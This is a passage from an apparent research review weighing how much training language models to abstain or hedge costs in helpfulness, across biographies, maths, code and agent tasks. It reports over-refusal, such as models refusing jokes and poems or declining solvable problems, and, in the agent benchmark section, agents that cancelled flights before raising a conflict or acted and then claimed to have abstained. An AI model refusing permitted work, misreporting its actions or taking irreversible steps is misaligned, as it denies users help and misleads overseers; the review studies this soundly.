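Chen and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing reward barely affected general helpfulness, avoided most of this problem. Their training cut the share of false claims in long answers by about 39%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. They checked only for contradictions, so the model was not penalised for true but obscure details. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, a safeguard that Wang and colleagues removed.

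Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compare several approaches using F1@K, averaged over five sets of requests. For Qwen3-4B the scores were:

| Training | Average F1@K |
|---|---|
| None | 60.6 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 37.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 59.7 |
| Keeping only the reliable parts | 63.2 |

The last method is Luo and colleagues' own. They checked the claims in each step of the model's reasoning, labelled the step reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 remove or tone down whatever in the answer came from unreliable steps. The model then learned to write both the labels and the edited answer. Wu and colleagues also removed doubtful claims from training answers, and their judge rated the result less helpful. Luo and colleagues count only correct claims towards helpfulness, so leaving out a false claim does not lower the score.

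### Writing doubt into the text

A model can also be trained to express uncertainty about a fact instead of silently omitting it. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a model's own answers into claims, checked them, and rewrote some of the false ones as statements such as "I am not sure when she was born." They then fine-tuned the model on the reassembled answers.

This taught the model to express doubt, but not always in the right places. The researchers then trained it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the better one. The worst answers in these pairs expressed doubt about true claims and stated false ones as fact.

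These are the average results per answer for Mistral-7B after both stages. The third set of requests covers subjects people had asked chatbots about.

| Test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Statements of doubt after training | Correct claims lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Chatbot subjects | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.39 |

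*LoGU* concludes that the method preserves the total information in the answers. That seems too generous, since the model lost 31% of its correct claims in biographies and 23% on LongFact. As with Wang and colleagues' reward, the model lost fewer correct claims for each error avoided in biographies than on LongFact, where most claims were right to begin with.

The model's statements of doubt were also less accurate on LongFact. The researchers counted one as justified if it concerned a specific fact that the model got wrong when asked directly. By this test, 81% of the doubts in biographies were justified, but only 55% of those on LongFact. Some of the writing was also confused. In one answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, the model gave his birth year and then wrote that it wasn't sure when he was born.

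Three people rated the helpfulness of answers to 100 requests. They preferred a version trained to express doubt in about 20% of its claims to the original model, but gave lower ratings when the target was 60%. They said it helped to know about an important gap, such as a missing birth date. But the answers they saw had correct, incorrect and uncertain claims marked, and their instructions tied helpfulness to the balance between the three. Their ratings therefore measure how much the answers would help a reader who could see which claims were false, which an ordinary reader can't. Wu and colleagues' judge, by contrast, had to disregard errors altogether.

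### When the user chooses the facts

Given an open request such as "Tell me about this film," a model can avoid topics it knows little about, and two models may express doubt about different things. To compare models fairly, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) specifies the facts that each paragraph must contain. A request about *The Godfather*, for example, might specify the director, producer, cast, release date and running time. Each fact has a reference answer. The researchers also ask the model for each fact separately five times, and count the fact as unknown if the model never gets it right.

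*LoGU* trained two models to express uncertainty and tested them on requests for long factual answers. Before training, Llama-3-8B correctly stated 81.6% of the facts it knew and expressed doubt about only 1.1% of those it didn't, even though the prompt asked it to express doubt when unsure. After training, the figures were 57.6% and 40.7%. The share of all facts it handled properly, by stating known ones correctly or doubting unknown ones, hardly changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

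The published rates imply roughly these results for every 100 facts requested:

| Result | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 38 | 52 | 39 |
| Expressed doubt | 1 | 26 | 2 | 26 |
| Wrong or left out | 42 | 36 | 46 | 34 |

Mistral lost about one correct statement for each failure it avoided, and Llama lost more than three. If they had expressed doubt at random, they would have lost about 1.1 and 1.4, respectively. About 60% of the doubt concerned facts outside the models' knowledge, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. But Llama also misstated or left out more of the facts within its knowledge than before training, which cancelled the benefit of the better-placed doubt.

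These results are much worse than those *LoGU* reports for biographies. This may be partly because a model writing freely can replace a subject it is unsure about with one it knows better. When the user has asked for specific facts, any omission leaves part of the request unanswered.

Training on short questions didn't solve the problem in long answers. After similar training on trivia alone, Llama expressed doubt about only 13.4% of the unknown facts in its paragraphs, compared with 38.6% when it answered the same questions one at a time. A developer who teaches abstention through trivia may therefore see little benefit or harm in long answers.

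### When is a shorter answer a loss?

The break-even rule for withheld answers also applies to claims. Cutting claims is worthwhile when an avoided error matters more to the reader than the correct claims lost with it. If an error harms a reader as much as a correct claim helps, the reader is better off with the shorter biographies from Wang and colleagues' Qwen, which lost 0.22 correct claims per error avoided, but worse off with its shorter LongFact answers, which lost 5.1. The true ratios are probably somewhat higher, because checkers like VeriScore reject many true claims and so overcount the errors avoided.

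As models learn more, their error rates will look less like those in the biographies and more like those on LongFact. The small models in these studies got most of their biographical claims wrong, while GPT-4o got more than 90% right. Removing claims from a GPT-4o biography without a good way to find the errors helps only readers for whom an error does eight or nine times as much harm as a correct fact does good.

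Counting claims also misses differences in their value. If a user asks whether they can take paracetamol with another medicine, the maximum daily dose matters far more than the year the drug was first sold. Some claims have no value at all. Amatya and colleagues found that about two in five biographies contained at least one true claim that didn't answer the request. Removing such claims would improve an answer, but it would show up in a claim count as lost detail.

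An omission that would mislead the reader is also worse than an admitted gap, even if an evaluator prefers the smoother text. If a biography leaves out a politician's conviction for fraud, the reader may assume there was none. If it says "I'm not sure how the trial ended", the reader still lacks the verdict but knows what to look up.

Brevity is hardest to justify when the user supplies the document, because the model can check every claim against the text instead of relying on memory. Suppose a tenant pastes in a long lease and asks what they have to do before moving out. An answer that mentions the cleaning and the keys but omits the required two months' notice contains no errors, yet it may leave the tenant owing another two months' rent.

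## What happens when models learn to abstain in coding and mathematics?

Researchers can test code by running it, and most mathematics problems have one final answer to check. They can therefore measure how much abstaining reduces a model's helpfulness on these tasks without the LLM judges that Yang and colleagues used to grade code.

These are also tasks where a partial answer may be of little use.

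### Why a partial program is worth less than a partial biography

If a biography leaves out a birth date, the other facts are still useful. But if a model writes a program to bill hotel guests and leaves out the function that counts their nights, the program can't print correct bills. It may not even start, because compilers, which translate code into a form the computer can run, typically handle only complete programs, according to *Execution of Partial State Machine Models* (2021). Similarly, an unfinished proof doesn't establish its theorem, even if every step is true.

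A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an answer has fifteen parts, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the model always knows when it is about to make a mistake. In a biography, it can skip the wrong facts and keep 95% of the content on average. In a program where each line depends on the ones before it, the model has to stop at the first line it would get wrong. On average it writes this share of the program:

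$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} 0.95^k \approx 0.68$$

Only $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of its programs are complete. Real models don't predict their errors perfectly, so they do worse.

One alternative is to return a program with some parts left blank. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023) describes a method that starts with the model's complete program and replaces parts of it with "holes", each of which stands for any stretch of code that fits the language's grammar. The method places the holes so that, with high probability, there is a way to fill them that gives the correct program.

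*Learning to Complete Code with Sketches* (2021) trains a model called Grammformer to choose where to leave holes in its code. The reward favours long suggestions with few holes but discourages wrong code. Grammformer suggests code while a developer is typing, so the developer can fill the holes, which the hotel owner probably couldn't do.

Software can also decline the whole task. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) proposes a rule for when to do this. The rule has a statistical guarantee if new tasks resemble the ones used to calibrate it. It performed about as well when the researchers calibrated it on one set of Python problems and tested it on another, but they didn't try other programming languages.

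### HALT teaches models to stop before a mistake

In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2025) trained four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to give partial answers. They fine-tuned the models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems.

Before any fine-tuning, the model writes five answers to each training question. Software splits each answer into fragments, such as single facts, steps in a solution or lines of code. A larger Llama model then checks the fragments against a reference answer or, for biographies, a Wikipedia article. In a biography, HALT deletes the wrong facts. In the other three domains, it deletes the first wrong fragment and everything after it, and adds "Unsure from here." The model then trains on the edited answers.

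HALT's threshold determines which of the five answers to edit. The 80% setting uses the most accurate answer, the 60% setting the second most accurate and the 40% setting the third. Editing usually removes more from a less accurate answer, so the 40% setting teaches the model to stop sooner.

One training problem describes a triangle with a base of 8 and a height of 5, inside a rectangle with the same base and height, and asks what fraction of the rectangle it fills. The full solution has four steps: the formula for the triangle's area, its value of 20, the rectangle's area of 40, and the answer, one half. The table compares the training examples for this problem with those for a biography of Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint:

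| Setting | Triangle: correct steps kept | Triangle: final answer given | Biography: facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 of 4 | No | 1 |
| 60% | 3 of 4 | No | 3 |
| 80% | 4 of 4 | Yes | 4 |

At the 60% setting, the reader of the biography still learns when the saint was born and died. The student working on the triangle problem gets both areas but not the fraction, though finding it takes only one more division.

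### What HALT costs in each domain

Franzmeyer and colleagues use precision and recall, which they call correctness and completeness, but count fragments instead of atomic claims. They measure completeness against a full answer. By these measures, the triangle solution at the 60% setting is 100% correct and 75% complete, though it would be 0% complete for a student who only wants the final answer.

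Changing the setting moved correctness by about ±17% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ±12% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on all four domains at the 40% setting averaged 87% correctness, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness was only 25%, about 53% of the level after ordinary fine-tuning.

These averages imply that, for answers that need 100 fragments, ordinary fine-tuning gives about 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while HALT gives about 25 correct and 4 wrong. HALT therefore loses about 0.5 correct fragments for each error it avoids, compared with about one if fragments were deleted at random. This is a good trade if fragments are useful on their own, as in a biography, but for code the calculation assumes that half a program is half as useful as a whole one.

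The next table shows F1 scores, which combine correctness and completeness, averaged over the four models. "Whole-answer abstention" means fine-tuning a model either to answer in full or to decline, and "random trimming" means shortening answers to the length of HALT's.

| Domain | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random trimming | Whole-answer abstention | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 19.5% | 6.0% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
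| Mathematics | 42.8% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 43.0% |
| Medicine | 72.5% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 72.3% |
| Coding | 36.0% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 38.5% |

HALT scores about the same as ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and medicine and slightly higher in the other two domains. It mostly trades completeness for correctness. In medicine, it does no better than trimming fragments at random, so it shows little sign of picking the right ones to omit.

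Whole-answer abstention did by far the most damage in coding, probably because these models rarely wrote an entirely correct program. Before fine-tuning, only 28% to 59% of their lines of code were correct, compared with 61% to 84% of the fragments in their medical answers. If the training data labels every program with a mistake "unknown", most of the examples are refusals, and the model learns to refuse nearly everything.

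HALT looks much better in coding if completeness counts only what the model could already do before fine-tuning. Its average F1 score is then 82%, compared with 62% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is a reasonable test of whether a model stays within its abilities, but the lower standard doesn't help someone who needs a working program.

These coding scores come from a Llama model that compared each program with a reference solution without running it. The model mislabeled an average of 1.14 lines in programs of about eight lines, compared with 0.27 of about ten facts in biographies. A correct program can also differ from the reference on every line. We therefore don't know how many working programs were lost because HALT made the model more cautious.

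Some of the loss comes from training the models on their own answers rather than on reference solutions. In a comparison without abstention, this lowered correctness by about 5 points in mathematics and 3 in coding, but by less than 1 in medicine.

### A judge's verdict on HALT

Franzmeyer and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare answers from the original 70-billion-parameter model with those of a version trained at the 60% setting. (They identify the judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.)

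| Domain | HALT wins | Original wins | Ties | HALT win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 97 | 50 | 3 | 66.0% |
| Mathematics | 49 | 59 | 42 | 45.4% |
| Medicine | 54 | 65 | 9 | 45.4% |
| Coding | 46 | 64 | 39 | 41.8% |
| All | 246 | 238 | 93 | 50.8% |

They conclude from the overall rate that HALT doesn't significantly harm general instruction-following, but a large gain in biographies raises that rate. In the other three domains combined, HALT won 149 comparisons and lost 188, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time. The questions also came from the same four domains as the training, so the test doesn't measure whether HALT makes a model worse at writing emails or stories.

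A variant called Add-On HALT may suit programmers better. It keeps the whole answer but marks everything from the first likely mistake onwards as "Uncertain". In mathematics, medicine and coding, its answers were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning, and the unmarked parts were about as accurate as HALT's shortened answers. The hotel owner would get a whole program and could show a developer where to start checking.

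### Mathematics problems with no answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question lacks information. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied this by training four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

This training sharply reduced abstention. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, even though its instructions allowed it to reply "I don't know." Wei and colleagues saw the same effect on factual questions when they used a right-or-wrong reward.

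To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed there were eighteen numbers and answered 37. A model trained on the mixture recognized that the starting point and length of the list weren't fixed, and answered that it didn't know.

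The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The last column averages five sets of solvable problems, from school mathematics to olympiads.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Solvable mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
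| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Restoring abstention lowered scores on solvable problems by two to four points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more useful with the mixture if more than about 4% of the problems it receives have no answer, assuming that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good and that every correct answer lost becomes an abstention.

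The reward itself encourages some over-abstention. On a solvable problem, only a correct answer earns 1, and on an unanswerable one, only "I don't know" does. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $s$ its chance of solving the problem if it does have an answer. Answering earns $(1-u)s$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so abstaining pays when

$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

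Abstaining is the better choice only if $u$ exceeds 47% for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time, but the threshold drops to 9% for one it would solve 10% of the time. The model therefore has an incentive to give up on hard problems even when it only slightly suspects they are faulty. The results fit this only loosely. Averaged over the four models, the number of correct answers fell by 8% on olympiad problems, 3% on school problems and 1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty.

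The largest drop, averaging seven points, came on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Over-abstention probably doesn't explain all of it, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to abstain on mathematics, yet its AMC23 score fell from 57% to 47%. Chance and the smaller number of solvable problems in the mixture may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues' mixed AIME results are similarly hard to interpret.

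Shi and colleagues also tried other proportions of unanswerable problems. With 1%, abstention hardly improved. With 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model declined about 90% of unanswerable problems only once the proportion reached 30%, which barely changed its accuracy on solvable ones. A developer would have to find the right proportion for each model.

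The labels were also imperfect, as two of the researchers found that about 13% of a sample of problems altered by o3-mini failed to meet the standard. If some of those problems still had answers, the training rewarded the model for not answering them.

The study doesn't show whether the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones, because all five sets of solvable problems were mathematical. The model declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions after training only on mathematics. This looks like the study's most impressive result, but a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to almost any factual question would do the same. To rule this out, researchers need to test answerable and unanswerable versions of the same kind of question.

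### Agents that should sometimes stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built such a test for agents, which are models that use software tools for tasks such as sending emails or booking flights. They tested 17 models without training them further, so the results show whether models that stop when appropriate also stop when they should continue, but not how much less helpful honesty training makes them.

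The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should finish the job. The other version differs in a single detail that makes finishing it wrong, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. It passes the pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability $a$ passes $a(1-a)$ of the pairs on average, or at most 25%.

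| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best score but make different mistakes. Compared with Gemini, Claude correctly abstains on about 14 more of every 100 tasks that call for abstaining, and correctly acts on about 14 fewer of every 100 that call for acting. If we compared only these two models, caution would seem to prevent one mistake for each task it leaves unfinished.

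Results from the two Gemini models suggest that a model can get better at abstaining with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained correctly 22 points more often than Gemini 3 Flash and acted correctly only about one point less often. They are different models, so training in abstention may not explain the gap. Across all models and types of problem, the trade-off between acting and abstaining correctly was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in one account for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

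An agent that didn't act wasn't necessarily over-abstaining, since it may have tried a difficult series of steps and failed. GPT-5.4, one of the 17 models tested, also judged whether each final reply counted as acting or abstaining. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, software separately checked whether the agent had taken the action. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and companies have released stronger ones since.

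When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 60% of runs. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that they had stopped. In 20%, they went ahead without objecting. In 3%, they acted and then claimed to have abstained.

An unfinished program usually leaves the user where they started, but an agent's partial work can leave them worse off. In one task, the user asks to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, so the user lost their seat.

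Agents were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They abstained correctly on 59% of tasks that would change something and 62% of tasks where the user only asked for information. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned output showing what was wrong.

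## Why does the measured cost differ between kinds of task?

Yang and colleagues' honesty-trained models did about as well as the original model on 1,320 everyday requests. Other models lost half the detail in their long answers, or nearly all of their skill at school mathematics. This gap could have several causes. Tasks differ in whether the prompt supplies the facts or the model must recall them, and in whether the prompt invites the model to abstain. Fine-tuning can also damage a model whatever it teaches, and some measurements miss a loss or create the appearance of one.

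### Facts from the prompt and facts from memory

Summaries and rewrites draw on text in the prompt, biographies draw on what the model has memorised, and stories have few facts to get wrong. If honesty training only makes a model withhold what it might not know, it should reduce helpfulness most on biographies and hardly at all on summaries and stories.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested part of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the harsher variant of R-Tuning, which replaces answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". They then asked it short factual questions with different documents attached. The table shows how often the model declined questions that it could answer from memory:

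| Documents in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% |

Adding one relevant document to the prompt made over-abstention rarer, as predicted, but adding ten irrelevant ones made it far more common. Text in the prompt therefore reduces over-abstention only if it contains the answer.

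Even then, the training did some harm. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions. With one relevant document, the model got 259 right and 41 wrong before training. Afterwards it got 238 right and 41 wrong, and declined 21, so it gave fewer correct answers without making fewer errors. The loss may be smaller when everything in the prompt is relevant, as when a user pastes in a single email. On a separate measure of how well the model used its documents, the score fell from 0.738 to 0.682 when one of the ten documents was relevant, but only from 0.759 to 0.750 when all ten were.

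Wang and colleagues' reward for error-free answers also halved the number of claims, even when the model was given a document. The reward favours answers that leave things out, wherever the facts come from.

The prediction about stories fails more clearly. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,468 crowd-sourced requests and replies. Before training, they tested whether the model knew each fact in the replies by asking it five questions about the fact, twice each. Another model then removed the facts the first model couldn't reliably recall. If too little remained, it replaced the whole reply with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." They trained a control model on the original replies.

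Becker and colleagues tested both models on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with instructions that software can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets. The control passed 57.5% and the honesty-trained model 54.3%, a difference of 17 requests. The honesty-trained model refused 30 requests outright, mostly for jokes, poems, riddles and raps, and those refusals account for 16 of the 17. On the 504 requests where the honesty-trained model's reply contained no refusal phrase, the two models' pass rates were nearly the same, at 56.5% and 56.3%.

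The refusals came from the training data, which contained 302 refusals, including one in reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" The method treats conventions, such as a haiku's three lines, as knowledge that the model must recall, so it can label a request for a poem "unknown". The loss of helpfulness in creative writing therefore depended on how the researchers labelled their examples as well as on how many facts a poem contains.

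An experiment on models' internal activity also suggests that abstention can spread beyond cases where a model lacks a fact. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity linked to abstaining on factual questions, then strengthens it while models reply to 50 casual openers. The abstention rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%, depending on the model. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. This intervention is much cruder than training, so the result shows only that such spread is possible.

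Training models to abstain could also make their stories duller, even if they never refuse to write one. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence from story writing and factual questions that invention and error partly share an internal mechanism. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compares three methods of reducing hallucination. Their effects on divergent creativity (producing many varied ideas) differed, but all three preserved convergent thinking (finding the one idea that fits). Neither study trained models to abstain, so they offer only indirect evidence that such training makes creative writing worse.

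### Does the prompt invite the model to abstain?

A model might learn to abstain only when the prompt says it may. Its measured helpfulness on the same task would then drop only when the prompt includes that instruction.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, meaning it tried to answer all of them.

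This is surprising, because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model writes. If the model almost never wrote "I don't know" without the instruction, there were almost no such replies to reward in that half of the training. Wang and colleagues didn't check this, and they don't report how the untrained model did without the instruction. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, which an application sends with every request.

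Yang and colleagues trained their model with such an instruction but left it out when they tested the model on everyday tasks. They measured almost no loss of helpfulness, but that may be because the model had no cue to abstain.

Prompt dependence can't explain everything, though. Becker and colleagues' model learned its refusals from ordinary requests, and it refused ordinary requests for jokes. Together, the two results suggest that a model tends to abstain on prompts that resemble the ones it learned to abstain on.

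Studies disagree about how far abstention carries over to new subjects. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models on questions about time, finds that abstention is hard to extend to other domains. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports some success with a model trained only on mathematics. On questions about subjects such as history, medicine and geography, the model abstained more when the prompt ended with a cautious phrase and tried to answer more when it ended with an optimistic one. If abstention doesn't carry over to writing, a writing test will show little over-abstention, but the training won't have made the model's writing more honest either.

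Instructing a model to abstain can also make it less helpful, even without any training. In *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, an instruction to abstain when appropriate greatly improved results on unanswerable questions but sharply reduced accuracy on answerable ones. The effect varies between models, since the leading models in *Honesty over Accuracy* rarely abstained even under heavy penalties.

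### What an "Unknown" option does

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied a smaller change to the prompt. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a statement was true or false given some facts. They added "Unknown" as a third choice, although every question still had a true-or-false answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to four-way multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

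Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. The models scored between 51% and 73% on the reasoning problems in LogiQA, the hardest multiple-choice set. They scored lower there than on most of the true-or-false questions, yet they chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time.

Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. Their main evidence is that replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. However, the prompts for the true-or-false questions allow a simpler explanation. When the researchers added a third option, they also changed the task from deciding whether a statement was true or false to deciding whether it was true, false or undetermined. They kept that wording when the third option was "Cerulean", so a model could sensibly take the word to mean "undetermined". The instructions for the multiple-choice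 questions didn't change.

The abstentions did withhold some good answers. When Ling and colleagues told the models to choose between true and false after all, 66% of the answers were right. Guessing would give 50%, so if a share $\alpha$ of the answers were known and the rest were guesses,

$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.66, \qquad \alpha = 0.32$$

So the model could work out an answer in about a third of the cases where it abstained. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the follow-up prompt also urged the model to pay more attention.

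To see where the habit comes from, Ling and colleagues compared Gemma models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They calculated how much false abstention came with each point of accuracy:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rise in false abstention}}{\text{rise in accuracy}}$$

On one set of logic questions, $\tau$ was between 0.8 and 1.5 for the two smallest models, so each point of accuracy came with roughly one point of false abstention. For the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, $\tau$ fell towards zero.

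Ling and colleagues say a ratio of about 1 roughly cancels the gain. That looks too pessimistic if the gain refers to questions without an "Unknown" option, because some of the withheld answers would have been wrong. In their own data from the commercial models, each point of abstention is associated with a 0.56-point loss of accuracy, which would cancel just over half of the gain.

The fall in $\tau$ suggests that experiments on small models may overstate the cost for large ones. Yang and colleagues' largest model also withheld fewer right answers than their smaller ones. However, *AbstentionBench* (2025) finds that larger models are no better at abstaining on questions that call for it.

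Instruction tuning teaches much more than honesty, so $\tau$ doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training. Ling and colleagues also warn that a partner company hosted the three commercial models, which performed very differently on its servers than the public versions did. The figures for those models may not hold elsewhere.

### Damage from the fine-tuning itself

If fine-tuning itself causes the harm, a model trained on similar data without abstention should get worse too. Wei and colleagues' control model was trained this way, and it lost most of its ability to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

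The cost should also change with the training procedure, even when the training material stays the same. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide such a comparison. They used CRaFT to teach three models to abstain when they lacked knowledge. They also used FalseReject, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model went through the two kinds of training separately, in both orders, and with the examples mixed together:

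| Training | Llama 8B: MMLU | Llama 8B: GSM8K | Qwen 7B: MMLU | Qwen 7B: GSM8K | Gemma 9B: MMLU | Gemma 9B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 70.8% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 67.5% | 71.1% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 51.8% |
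| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 45.3% |
| Both mixed | 55.4% | 52.3% | 64.3% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 46.3% |

Llama lost 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K when safety training came first, but almost nothing when knowledge training came first. The order mattered less for the other two models, though they also did worse on both tests with safety training first. The order also affected abstention on TriviaQA, where Llama lost about 0.7 right answers for each wrong one it avoided when knowledge training came first, and 1.8 when safety training came first.

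Knowledge training alone slightly raised Llama's and Qwen's scores on MMLU, a test of school subjects, but cut their scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by more than 20 points. Anyone who tested the models only on MMLU would have missed the damage to their mathematics.

The damage was also reversible. After knowledge training, Llama's GSM8K score fell from 65.5% to 42.3%, and safety training then raised it to 66.6%, so the model had evidently not lost the ability to do arithmetic. CRaFT may have weakened the model's tendency to work through problems, and FalseReject, which trains on structured reasoning, may have restored it, though Son and colleagues didn't test this.

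Some of the marks lost on MMLU and GSM8K could be refusals rather than ordinary damage, since the published accuracies don't separate refusals from wrong answers. With safety training first, Llama refused 75% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 15% in the other order. Son and colleagues also found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal activity, so training for one may well strengthen the other.

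Becker and colleagues did make this separation. Their honesty-trained model scored 81.3% on GSM8K, compared with 83.6% for the control, and neither model refused any problems. In a typical mistake, the model calculated the tip on a pizza but didn't add the price of the pizza. The control solved 102 problems that the honesty-trained model got wrong, and the reverse was true for 71. If each of those 173 problems had been equally likely to favour either model, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time.

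That calculation covers chance in the choice of problems but not differences between training runs, which Becker and colleagues consider the likely cause. Their version of FLAME, which refused about as often as the control in their other tests, also scored 81.3%. On a set of programming problems, the honesty-trained model scored 84.3%, slightly above the control's 83.8%. The same training therefore made the model fail some IFEval prompts by refusing them and lowered its mathematics score for another reason, but it did not measurably reduce its coding ability.

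### Can the measurements explain the gap?

A ceiling in the scores would make losses look smallest on tasks where the original model already did well. GPT-4's scores for Yang and colleagues' models fit this, since they fell most in code, which had the lowest starting score. But Auto-J's scores had no such ceiling and still showed little change, even in code. Each group also had too few requests to reveal a modest loss.

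Judges that penalize expressions of doubt should lower scores wherever answers contain hedges, but not where software checks the result. EMBER showed that this bias can be large, but it can't explain the biggest losses in mathematics. Those were on GSM8K, which is scored only by comparing final numbers.

Researchers measure helpfulness differently depending on the task. They count the claims in a biography, run a program's code or ask a judge to assess it, and usually have only a rating from 1 to 10 for an email. A large loss of helpfulness in biographies and a small one in emails may partly reflect the difference between counting and rating.

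The choice of measure strongly affects Becker and colleagues' results. They scored biographies with a version of FActScore that counts every refusal as fully accurate. The honesty-trained model scored 76.4% and the control 34.1%, but the honesty-trained model refused 252 of 500 requests and gave half as many supported facts in total as the control. Without the refusals, its score would be about 52%.

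IFEval checks only whether a reply follows the instructions about form, so a reply that makes false claims can pass. The control passed with an essay that wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent president in the 2000 election, while the honesty-trained model failed because it refused to write the essay. Four of the 30 refusals passed, but only because they happened to fit the required form. Refusing therefore counts in a model's favour on the biography task but usually counts against it on IFEval.

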